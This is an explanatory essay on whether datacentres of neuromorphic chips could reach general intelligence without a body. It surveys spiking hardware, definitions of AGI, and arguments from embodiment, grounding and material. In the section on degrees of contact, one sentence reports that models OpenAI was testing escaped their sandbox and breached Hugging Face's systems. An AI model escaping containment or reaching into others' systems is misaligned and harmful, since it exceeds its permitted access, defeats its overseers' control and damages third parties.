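# Could networked neuromorphic chips reach artificial general intelligence without human-like physical interaction with the world?

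## What the question asks: chips, bodies and general intelligence

Neuromorphic computing is computer engineering modelled on the nervous system. A neuromorphic chip usually contains spiking neurons, which send a brief pulse only when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. It stores data next to where it processes them and computes only when signals arrive. Engineers can link thousands of these chips in a datacentre, much as AI companies link conventional processors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work or, on a more demanding definition, in everything they can do.

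Researchers disagree about whether a datacentre of neuromorphic chips could reach AGI without anything like human senses or movement. Some think it never could, because general intelligence needs a body that acts on the world and registers the results. Some think silicon is the wrong material. Others think neither the chips nor the lack of a body limits AI.

Two questions often run together here. The hardware question is whether the kind of chip matters. The contact question is whether contact with the world matters, and if so how much and of what sort. They come apart easily. Someone who believes that intelligence needs a body will expect a bodiless cluster of ordinary processors to fail just as surely as a neuromorphic one. Someone who believes that ordinary chips lack an essential property of brains will not change their mind when an engineer puts those chips inside a robot. Crossing the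 two questions gives four combinations:

| | No body | A body |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips | GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that acts through software | A robot or self-driving car that runs its neural networks on graphics processors |
| Neuromorphic chips | Hala Point, Intel's machine of 1,152 linked chips | A robot with a spiking chip for vision or control |

The dispute concerns the bottom-left cell, and the most capable AI systems are in the cell directly above it. OpenAI trained one of them, Astra, on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). If such a system reached AGI, that would show that a body isn't necessary, and the remaining question about neuromorphic chips would be whether they could run an equally capable system at an acceptable cost. Failure would show much less, because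 it could result from the missing body, the training method, the data or something nobody has thought of yet.

### How a neuromorphic chip works

The commonest model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Each neuron holds one number, its potential. At every time step the potential shrinks by a fixed proportion (the leak), and the neuron adds whatever input has just arrived:

potential now = leak × previous potential + input

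If the neuron's potential reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and the potential returns to zero. With a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.4 per step, the potential is 0.4 after the first step and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76 after the second. At the third step it reaches 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.4 = 1.084, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires.

With the input halved to 0.2, the same neuron needs seven steps to fire. With an input of 0.1 it never fires, because the leak removes almost as much as each step adds and the potential approaches 1 without reaching it. The timing of the pulses therefore reflects the strength of the signal. The timing of the inputs matters too, because each neuron has a short, fading memory of what has just reached it. Two inputs of 0.6 on consecutive steps make the neuron fire (0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14), but if the second comes five steps after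 the first, the potential reaches only about 0.95 and the neuron doesn't fire.

A GPU, by contrast, treats a layer of a neural network as a matrix, a grid of numbers in which each entry is the strength, or weight, of one connection. If 1,000 inputs feed 1,000 units, the grid holds a million weights. In ordinary dense computation, the GPU performs a million multiplications on every pass, even where the input is zero. In a spiking network of the same shape, suppose only 20 of the 1,000 inputs fire at a given step. An event-driven chip performs 1,000 additions for each of those 20 pulses and none for the 980 silent inputs, for a total of 20,000 additions, plus about a thousand multiplications for the leak. The connections need no multiplication because a pulse is either present or absent, so the chip can simply add the weight. This advantage disappears in a network where most neurons fire most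 of the time.

A conventional computer keeps its processor and memory separate, so it spends time and energy moving data between them as well as doing arithmetic. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. Smolaks (2025), in *Emerging tech*, a briefing for the datacentre research firm Uptime Institute, attributes much of the complexity of modern GPUs to the effort of working around it. A neuromorphic design stores the weights where the chip uses them, which removes most of this traffic.

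Pulses do travel between neurons, and *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which each message carries little more than the address of the neuron that fired. These messages can cross between chips and boards, which lets engineers build racks holding hundreds of millions of neurons or more. The paper also counts local learning among the field's advantages. Backpropagation, the dominant way to train neural networks, uses a lot of power because it sends error signals back through every layer. Under a local rule, each connection adjusts itself based on nearby activity, so a chip could in principle keep learning while it runs. Kudithipudi and colleagues grant that conventional engineering could arrive at the same optimisations, but they bet that copying evolution's solutions will be quicker.

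Neuromorphic designs come in two broad types. In a mixed-signal design, which combines analogue and digital circuits, each neuron is a physical circuit whose potential is an actual voltage and whose leak is charge draining away. In a digital design, the potential is a number that the chip calculates and updates. The SpiNNaker machine at the University of Manchester, for instance, simulates its neurons in software on a million conventional processor cores. Digital systems are larger and, Smolaks notes, less efficient than mixed-signal ones.

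Given enough time and electricity, a GPU could compute anything that a digital neuromorphic chip can. The choice of digital hardware therefore probably matters only through speed, cost and the kinds of network that researchers find practical to try. Whether analogue hardware matters in other ways is more debatable, because no two analogue circuits are exactly alike and their behaviour depends partly on the material.

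It is not always clear whether a chip counts as neuromorphic. IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory beside computation but runs conventional neural networks rather than spiking ones. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it out of their count of neuromorphic systems for roughly that reason.

### Degrees of contact with the world

"Without human-like physical interaction" could describe a drone or a machine in a locked room. Several cases lie between no contact with the world and a body like ours, and they differ in whether the system works in a closed loop, meaning its outputs affect its later inputs.

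| Contact with the world | Example | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A network running on a sealed machine | No |
| Text and software tools | A model that searches the web, writes programs and runs them | Yes |
| Recorded images and video | A network that learns from film | No |
| A simulated body | A virtual animal in a physics simulator | Yes |
| A real but non-human body | A drone, a car, a robot arm | Yes |
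| A human-like body | A humanoid robot with hands and a sense of touch | Yes |

The rows have no single order, because richer sensory input does not always come with more interaction. Recorded video carries far more than text does about how things look and move, but it plays the same way whatever the viewer does. Software tools convey almost nothing about weight or texture, yet they give the model feedback on its actions. When a program it wrote fails, it receives an error message, and its next attempt depends on that message. Someone who thinks intelligence needs rich sensation will therefore rank the rows differently from someone who thinks it needs the consequences of its own actions.

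Embodiment, in the usual technical sense, does not require a physical body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, defines an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated system that is autonomous and in feedback with an environment, taking in information through sensors and acting through actuators. The definition also includes an identity that persists through time and, usually, a body with physical constraints. A model that reads and writes text through a web browser is a doubtful case under this definition, because it has feedback but nothing much like a body, and often little that persists from one task to the next.

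Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Because their definition of embodiment includes simulations, someone could accept that hypothesis and still believe that a datacentre might reach AGI without a robot, provided that part of the datacentre simulated a body and a world for it to act in. The claims that the body must be human-like or that it must be physical are both much stronger.

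The sealed machine at the other end of the table is mostly a thought experiment. A datacentre with an internet connection can read what people publish, send messages, spend money and give instructions to people, who can act physically. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration, Astra booked a tennis court and searched for food while it worked on other tasks. Fried also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the "powerful AI" he expects as having no physical embodiment, yet able to operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

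A datacentre that steers a robot arm over a network arguably belongs in the first table's column for systems with bodies. It may still lack sensorimotor coupling, the continuous link in which movement changes sensation and sensation guides movement. A person catching a ball adjusts many times before the ball lands. An agent that sends a command and reads the result some seconds later also has a closed loop, but a slower and coarser one. A large part of the contact question is whether this difference matters for general intelligence or only for physical skills such as catching.

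### What would count as general intelligence

Whether networked neuromorphic chips could reach AGI without human-like physical interaction depends heavily on what "AGI" means, and researchers use the term in at least two senses. In the cognitive sense, an AGI matches capable people across the full range of mental work, excluding physical skill. In the broader sense, it matches people in everything they can do, including physical skill and learning from lived experience.

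AI developers more often use the cognitive sense. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Position*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", and found that most concern non-physical tasks. Their scheme grades systems by breadth and performance. A "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They judged that no public system had reached that level when they wrote.

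One principle that Morris and colleagues propose is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, had in mind systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", which might seem to favour brain-like machinery. Morris and colleagues drop that condition, pointing to the success of language models that do not learn as people do. On their account, the type of chip matters only if some types turn out to be unable to produce the required performance.

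The other principle leaves physical tasks out of the requirements. But Morris and colleagues concede that a system might still need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks demand. A definition can therefore settle whether physical tasks are part of the test, but whether a system needs a body to pass it is an empirical question.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the cognitive sense more exact. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It derives ten components of cognition from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The components include general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% means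 AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind, not the equipment through which it senses and moves. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it assumes that the mind can be separated from its sensors and actuators, at least for measurement, which some defenders of embodiment would dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the definition also doesn't settle whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform on request, so a system that could do everything when prompted and did nothing otherwise might still qualify.

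Definitions that cover the full range of human abilities, including physical ones, are rarer and tend to come from people who think about robots. Morris and colleagues discuss one of the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposed tasks, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. It is similar to the "Coffee Test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), a review of research on embodied AI, lays out five levels, from a robot that reliably performs a single task, such as grasping an object, to an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of people's daily needs. Such a definition rules out a datacentre with no robot attached, which leaves little of interest to dispute. The contested claim is that a system without a body could not reach AGI even in the cognitive sense.

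Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, thinks the term AGI now does more harm than good. In a personal statement that Fellous and colleagues published, he argues that in the 2000s it meant a human-like ability to learn new tasks and adapt to novel situations, but by the 2020s it had come to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work. He expects these two targets to need different machines. He thinks language models with software tools lead towards the economic target, which he compares to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, a system that people can ask anything and that has no goals of its own. Human-like AI, he argues, requires continual learning, thinking that simulates outcomes internally instead of "talking to think", and some form of embodiment to ground concepts, meaning to connect them to the things they stand for. He predicts the first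 genuine examples of human-like AI by the mid-2030s and does not think they will be language models.

Kanan's division is useful, but his two targets do not exactly match the cognitive sense and the full human range. Plenty of economically valuable work is physical. Continual learning, which he assigns to the human-like target, is already part of the cognitive definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and both of their models scored zero on it. A system could meet that requirement without ever touching anything. Still, his division shows how someone can believe that bodiless systems will transform the economy but never be intelligent in the way that people are.

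AI laboratories have redefined AGI somewhat in 2026, though less than the year's announcements might suggest. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but did not define AGI. The company's working definition is still the one in its 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that might include physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

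When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified. The launch materials did not formally claim AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The definition once mattered contractually because Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until AGI arrived. One version of the agreement, quoted in the software developer Simon Willison's history of the clause, would have required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

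Google DeepMind's definition has been steadier. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in February 2026 that he had always defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can" (quoted in The News' *New AGI benchmark*). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the laboratory's most detailed new work, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each faculty with tasks it has not seen, and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Like Morris and colleagues, they judge what a system accomplishes, not how, so the test does not consider which chip the system runs on.

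Their position on the body is less clear-cut. They set touch, smell and temperature aside for now because they consider the importance of those senses for intelligent behaviour unclear, and they say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. But they include motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, in the faculty of generation, alongside writing, speech and computer use. They also leave open how to combine results within a faculty into one score. A bodiless system that writes and speaks better than most people could therefore score above or below the human median on generation, depending on how much weight the evaluators give to motor control.

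## The case that general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers would give the body far more weight than a single scored ability. Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that general intelligence requires embodiment, and call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that it may play a crucial role. They allow that language models may already show *simulated* general intelligence, and suggest that embodiment may be the way from there to *actual* general intelligence.

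Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, gives the reasoning behind this in a personal statement in the same report. Brains and bodies evolved together, she writes, and coordinating the body's movement "is the ultimate point of neural function". A brain receives input from the outside world only through the sense organs and acts on that world only through muscles and the body's other actuators. She is more cautious about AI, writing that building embodied systems "may be a necessary path towards developing intelligence".

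From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence rests on bodily skill and practical know-how that nobody can write out as rules, so the rule-following programs of his day would never match it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like walking robots and argued in 1991 that perception and action can produce intelligent behaviour without a central model of the world.

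The case today rests on four arguments. Their requirements for general intelligence range from a living organism down to a program that can run its own experiments.

### Every known example has a body

- Every agent that people agree is generally intelligent has a body.
- The likeliest reason is that a body helps to produce general intelligence.
- So a system without a body will probably never be generally intelligent.

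Fellous and colleagues add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees lies on a continuum with human behaviour, so human intelligence looks like an extension of something that animals developed while controlling their bodies. In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) also cite the fact that all known intelligence is embodied when they propose embodied AI as the next step towards AGI.

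All of these cases come from one evolutionary history, and they share cells, a metabolism and parents as well as bodies. Natural selection also works only on things that survive and reproduce, and on Earth such things have always had bodies. Evolution would therefore almost certainly have produced embodied intelligence whether or not intelligence needs a body, so we can't use these cases to decide whether it does.

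Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, counts embodiment among the requirements for general intelligence but concedes that the field works from "a sample of one". He therefore keeps a requirement only if a system that lacked it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. Under this sensible rule, known examples aren't enough to show that intelligence needs a body. The case also has to explain what a bodiless system would be unable to do, and why. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, suspect that there is nothing a bodiless system would be unable to do. They regard survival as one very long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and they think a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also produce intelligence.

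The case also depends on how intelligence is defined. Fellous and colleagues describe it broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. A datacentre doesn't reproduce, so it fails to meet that description however well it reasons. They also distinguish simulated from actual general intelligence. If a bodiless system matched people on every mental task, a defender of the embodiment hypothesis could still call its intelligence "simulated", so it isn't clear what result would count against the hypothesis. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recommends a general notion of intelligence that is not tied to any particular embodiment, but accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the human body. If AGI is defined by cognitive performance, simulated general intelligence would be enough.

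### Brains evolved to run bodies, and bodies do part of the work

- Brains evolved, and develop in each animal, as controllers of particular bodies.
- Part of an animal's intelligent behaviour comes from the mechanics of its body, with little or no neural computation.
- So a brain alone, or a machine modelled on one, lacks part of what makes animals intelligent.

When a person walking over rough ground steps on a stone, the knee and ankle give and the tendons stretch, absorbing much of the shock before the brain can respond. A robot with stiff legs has to measure the stone, calculate new joint positions and drive its motors there within a fraction of a second. The springy leg in effect solves part of the control problem through its material. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, trace this idea to Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who argued in 1999 that animals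 and robots move as they do partly because of their shape, friction and distribution of mass, not only because a central controller directs them.

*Breaking the jar*, an earlier essay in The Transmitter by Brunton and a co-author, describes a video in which a dead trout sways in a current and then surges upstream towards a small rock. Its flexible body responds to the swirls of water that the rock sheds, without any neural activity.

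Nervous systems are also matched to their bodies. A follow-up paper published in April 2026 by Fellous and colleagues, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as first author, gives several examples. A fly's visual system suits the patterns of motion its own flight creates. An owl locates sounds by the tiny difference in when they reach its two ears, and its brain is calibrated to the width of its head. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and the paper attributes the adaptability of human hands to this dense sensing combined with vision and the sense of limb position.

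Defenders of this view usually extend it to abstract thought by citing the roboticist Hans Moravec. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, quote his description of abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", which works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They infer that most of the work of building general AI is in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller.

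AI has since advanced in the opposite order. According to the April paper itself, AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table". If legal reasoning required a machine to have sensorimotor skill, AI should not have passed the bar exam first. A defender can answer that AI got its competence from text written by people with bodies. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the case for a body because it concedes that a system can acquire at least some of the benefits of a body second-hand.

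The examples from mechanics have a narrower problem. A springy knee reduces the computation needed for walking, which doesn't help a system that doesn't walk. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that choosing actions in physical space does not differ in principle from choosing them in more abstract spaces, such as language, so optimising a machine for movement may improve only its movement. An organ's origin also doesn't determine what it can do now. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute and a co-author of both *NeuroAI and Beyond* papers, thinks that language grew out of the brain's systems for sensing and movement, but he also notes that planning can happen without direct sensory input or motor output.

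### Acting lets a learner test causes

- General intelligence requires knowing what would happen if one acted.
- Recorded data show what goes with what, and this usually fits several different accounts of what causes what.
- A learner that can act can find out which account is right, and can choose the action that will teach it most.
- So general intelligence requires a learner that acts on its world.

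Suppose storms come on 20 days out of every 100. A barometer's needle drops on 18 of those days, and also on 4 of the 80 calm ones. When the needle is low, then, a storm follows 18 times out of 22, or 82% of the time. The records alone do not show whether low needles bring storms or whether something else, such as falling air pressure, produces both. If someone pushes the needle down by hand on randomly chosen days, storms still come 20% of the time. More records of the same kind would not reveal this difference between observing a low needle and intervening to lower it.

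Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the company AMI Labs, thinks infants learn physics partly in this way. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that most six-month-olds don't yet know that every unsupported object falls, while ten-month-olds do. Between those ages, babies in high chairs throw their toys on the floor one after another and watch. A helium balloon fascinates them because they have just learned to expect objects to fall.

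LeCun builds a general account of curiosity on this. A learner predicts the outcome of each action it might take and estimates how reliable each prediction is. It then takes an action whose outcome it is unsure of, observes the result and corrects its model if the prediction was wrong. Fellous and colleagues also want AI research to move from passive prediction on fixed datasets to predicting the consequences of the learner's own actions. They add that nobody yet knows how to check properly whether an animal or a machine has learned a robust model of the world. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment on kittens, in which the kitten that controlled its own movement developed normal vision and its passive partner did not.

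Passive learning can reveal somewhat more about causes than the barometer example suggests. LeCun himself points to astronomy, where people cannot intervene but have still built models he calls "kind of causal". Passive data can also include reports of other people's interventions. Someone who reads that pushing the needle down brought no storm learns the result without doing the experiment, and libraries hold many such reports. But a reader cannot request another experiment when the reports run out.

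The main reply accepts that an agent must interact with an environment, but holds that the interaction need not involve hands, eyes or anything human. This idea is central to Ma and Narayanan's account of causal understanding. An agent can learn which changes it caused by acting in a consistent environment, getting feedback and acting again. The environment can be digital, so a program can learn this way by editing code and rerunning the tests.

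Some defenders of embodiment do not think it requires a human-like body. Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it can perceive, interact with and learn from its environment. Their example is an intelligent router in a telecommunications network, which senses traffic, adapts to it and redirects it. By that standard, a datacentre without robots could count as embodied.

What an agent learns depends on where it can act. An agent that runs ten thousand programs will learn a lot about programs but very little about cracking eggs. A datacentre that directs laboratory equipment could also test physical causes, though more slowly than a baby playing with toys. The argument that intelligence needs a body therefore counts strongly against a machine that is sealed off or only reads, but for a networked machine that can act, the question is how much the lack of a body would limit what it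 learns.

### Words need a connection to things

- Words have meaning because they connect to the things they stand for.
- People make that connection by perceiving and handling those things.
- A system that has met only words has connections only between words.
- So it does not know what the words mean, and general intelligence requires that it should.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad proposed tying a basic stock of words to the senses. A learner that can identify horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from a description.

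In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to say because it has never seen a bear, a stick or an attack.

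The April paper by Fellous and colleagues uses the word "heavy" as an example. A child has spent months picking things up before hearing the word, and its meaning comes from the strain in the child's arms and the thud when something falls. A language model's version is based on which words tend to appear near "heavy" in text. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" "if it has never grasped anything".

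Harnad's solution weakens the argument that grounding requires a body, because it requires only some words to connect directly to the senses. Cameras and microphones might supply those connections, and Bender and Koller accept that other kinds of data, paired with text, could provide some of what text lacks. Ma and Narayanan define grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on things outside the symbols, and those things can be digital. On this view, an agent that creates a file, finds it again and notices when somebody deletes it has grounded the word "file" about as well as any person has. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that thinking may not require sensory grounding at all.

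Ma and Narayanan's argument has weaknesses. They define intelligence by four traits (motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience) and then show that a digital agent could have each of them. When a critic objects that only a body gives physical intuition, they reply that this may be true but that intelligence does not require physical intuition. The paper offers little to persuade a reader who thinks it does. Ma and Narayanan also concede that digital environments carry far less information than the physical world, and that for this practical reason AI will probably come first from embodied systems.

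Unlike the more philosophical versions of the argument, the octopus story can be tested, because the octopus's ignorance shows up in its answers. If a system trained mostly on text gives advice about bears and sticks as good as a sensible person's, a defender of the argument can say either that text carried enough meaning after all or that the system performs well without understanding. The second claim may be true and important, but it would not rule out AGI in the cognitive sense.

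### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun argues that text is not enough by comparing the amount of it with what a child sees. In 2026 he estimated that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He said a child takes in about as much through the eyes in four years. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs" (large language models).

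The inputs appear in TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. A competitive model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and at roughly three bytes each these come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's share is 15,000 waking hours at two million bytes a second:

15,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.08 × 10¹⁴ bytes

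An older version of the comparison, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out, favoured the child much more.

| | Older version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes of text | 1 to 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| Bytes per second through both eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Child's total bytes | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁴ |
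| Child compared with model | 50 times as much | about the same |

The models' total grew because developers now train on more text. The child's total fell tenfold because the newer estimate assumes the equivalent of one byte a second for each optic nerve fibre instead of ten. The totals are only rough guides, since one assumption about nerve fibres can change the answer tenfold. Equal numbers of bytes also do not mean equal amounts of useful information. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas text is a condensed record of what many people have already worked out. LeCun thinks the repetition in vision helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find.

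The comparison suggests that text is a small sample of what there is to learn about the physical world. It does not show that a learner needs a body, since the bytes are visual and a camera can collect them. TeamDay reports that people upload 15,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. The volume of visual data also can't be what makes children intelligent, because children who are born blind become intelligent too.

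LeCun's own remedy is a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. Brown University (2026), reporting a talk he gave there, lists the data he would train it on: images, video, audio, scientific data and other sources that language-model developers tend to ignore. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a simplified description of each scene that leaves out unpredictable details. It then makes its predictions in terms of that description instead of predicting every pixel of a video. LeCun therefore only partly supports the view that AGI needs a body. He agrees that language models lack something basic, but much of what he would add could come from recordings.

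### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Zador and colleagues object that this test ignores the abilities that people share with other animals. In their embodied Turing test, an artificial animal passes if observers cannot distinguish its behaviour from that of its living counterpart. An artificial beaver has to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel has to jump through trees. When Zador and colleagues proposed the test in 2023, they judged that no AI system was close to passing it.

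They suggest approaching it in roughly the order evolution did. Almost all animals move towards food and away from threats, so a system would learn that first. Later it would learn to combine sight with smell, find its way back to earlier places, weigh rewards against dangers and handle objects precisely. They expect that once a system matched one species, researchers could adapt it to others fairly easily, perhaps even to humans.

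The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a fully virtual test, in which observers watch the animal in a simulated environment, and cites a virtual rat that learned varied behaviour by trial and error. A datacentre could therefore pass without a physical body. The choice of chip does not matter either, because the test measures only behaviour. A rival proposal, *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), also requires a model's internal representations to match recordings from real brains.

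The embodied Turing test is an attractive research target because it is demanding and animals provide a standard to measure against, but it is a poor test of whether general intelligence needs a body. A human engineer would fail the beaver's version, and that wouldn't show that the engineer lacked general intelligence. A machine that passed would have an animal's skills. Whether it would then be close to human thought depends on Moravec's claim about where abstract thought comes from, which the embodied Turing test doesn't test.

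### What this means for a neuromorphic datacentre

The case for the body is strongest against the plan to reach general intelligence by copying a brain's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, into chips. According to the April paper, a connectome alone cannot produce behaviour, because an animal's nervous system acts on the world through muscles and joints that the diagram leaves out.

Some brain circuits learn from signals that depend on having a body. One example is the reflex that steadies your gaze when your head moves. When it becomes inaccurate, such as when you get new glasses, the image slips across the retina with each turn of the head. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, detects the slip and recalibrates the reflex over hours or days. A perfect copy of this circuit in a datacentre would never receive the error signal it learns from, because it would have no head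 to turn and no image to slip. Much of the brain consists of similar loops that run out through the body and back. Connecting the copy to an arbitrary robot may not help much. Fellous and colleagues warn that a neural design that doesn't match a body's constraints may be inefficient or may not work at all.

In *Why Neuromorphic Computing Isn't on the Critical Path to General AI* (2021), technology analyst Rob Enderle applied this reasoning to neuromorphic hardware. He argued that the brain is one part of a body that computes collectively, so anyone who wants to emulate a human must recreate the other parts too. He then recommended deep learning as the more promising route, but deep learning systems usually lack bodies too, so the lack of a body can't explain his preference. His actual objection is that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it, which is a reasonable concern but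 doesn't show that general intelligence needs a body.

Researchers who copy brains have responded by copying the body too. The fruit fly's connectome has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and early simulations based on it have produced plausible rhythms for moving the legs. Brunton's group plans to connect such a network to a simulated fly body. According to the April paper, a coarse neuromorphic version of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years. If a simulated body is good enough, the brain and body could both run in a datacentre.

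However, a neuromorphic datacentre need not copy a brain. If engineers use the chips as efficient computers to run a network trained on text, video and software tasks, its lack of a body is no more of an objection than it is for a cluster of GPUs. Sejnowski imagines something in between, a "neuromorphic LLM" with connections that change quickly enough to hold a train of thought for hours and a body that interacts with the world. He thinks such a system might begin to reason the way people do, and suggests starting with self-driving cars, which already have limited autonomy.

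A system might need a body only while it is learning. The arguments about causes and about words mostly concern learning, and learning can happen elsewhere. The April paper describes a future in which fleets of robots pool their experience. If the robots used digital chips, engineers could copy the resulting network into a datacentre, where it would keep what the robots had learned but have no body. Fellous and colleagues would probably call this incomplete, since they think an intelligent agent must go on adapting to its surroundings, and a copied network would know only the world its robots had met. Copying would be harder with analogue chips because of the small differences between them.

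## The case that silicon is the wrong material, however brain-like

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks human intelligence depends on the chemistry of living cells (*Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, 2026). If she is right, a silicon system would fall short of it even with hands, eyes and years of practice in using them. So a fleet of robots that gathered experience for a datacentre would not satisfy her, though it might satisfy someone who thinks general intelligence needs a body.

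Philosophers call a process medium independent if it can run in any material that has the right structure. Morse code works with flashes of light, sounds or marks in a notebook, because only the difference between short and long matters. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out that digestion is different, because it consists of particular reactions between particular substances. Piccinini thinks the brain's computations are medium independent, like Morse code, but on Chirimuuta's view they are, for practical purposes, much more like digestion.

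### What it would take to reproduce a brain in silicon

Many things are possible in principle and hopeless in practice. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, but, as Chirimuuta remarks, nobody could build one big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. She thinks philosophers of mind have paid too much attention to what computers could do with unlimited time and energy. She therefore calls a system's abilities *practically* medium independent only if both of these conditions hold:

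1. People could feasibly implement a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for every ability that observers have found in the system.

A computer is practically medium independent if people could feasibly build it from fundamentally different materials, such as silicon or living cells. "Feasibly" means with the resources people can reasonably expect to have, leaving out speculative inventions. Digital computers meet this standard, and so do most analogue ones. For example, some old analogue machines calculated with a turning metal disc, and a rigid plastic disc would have done the same job.

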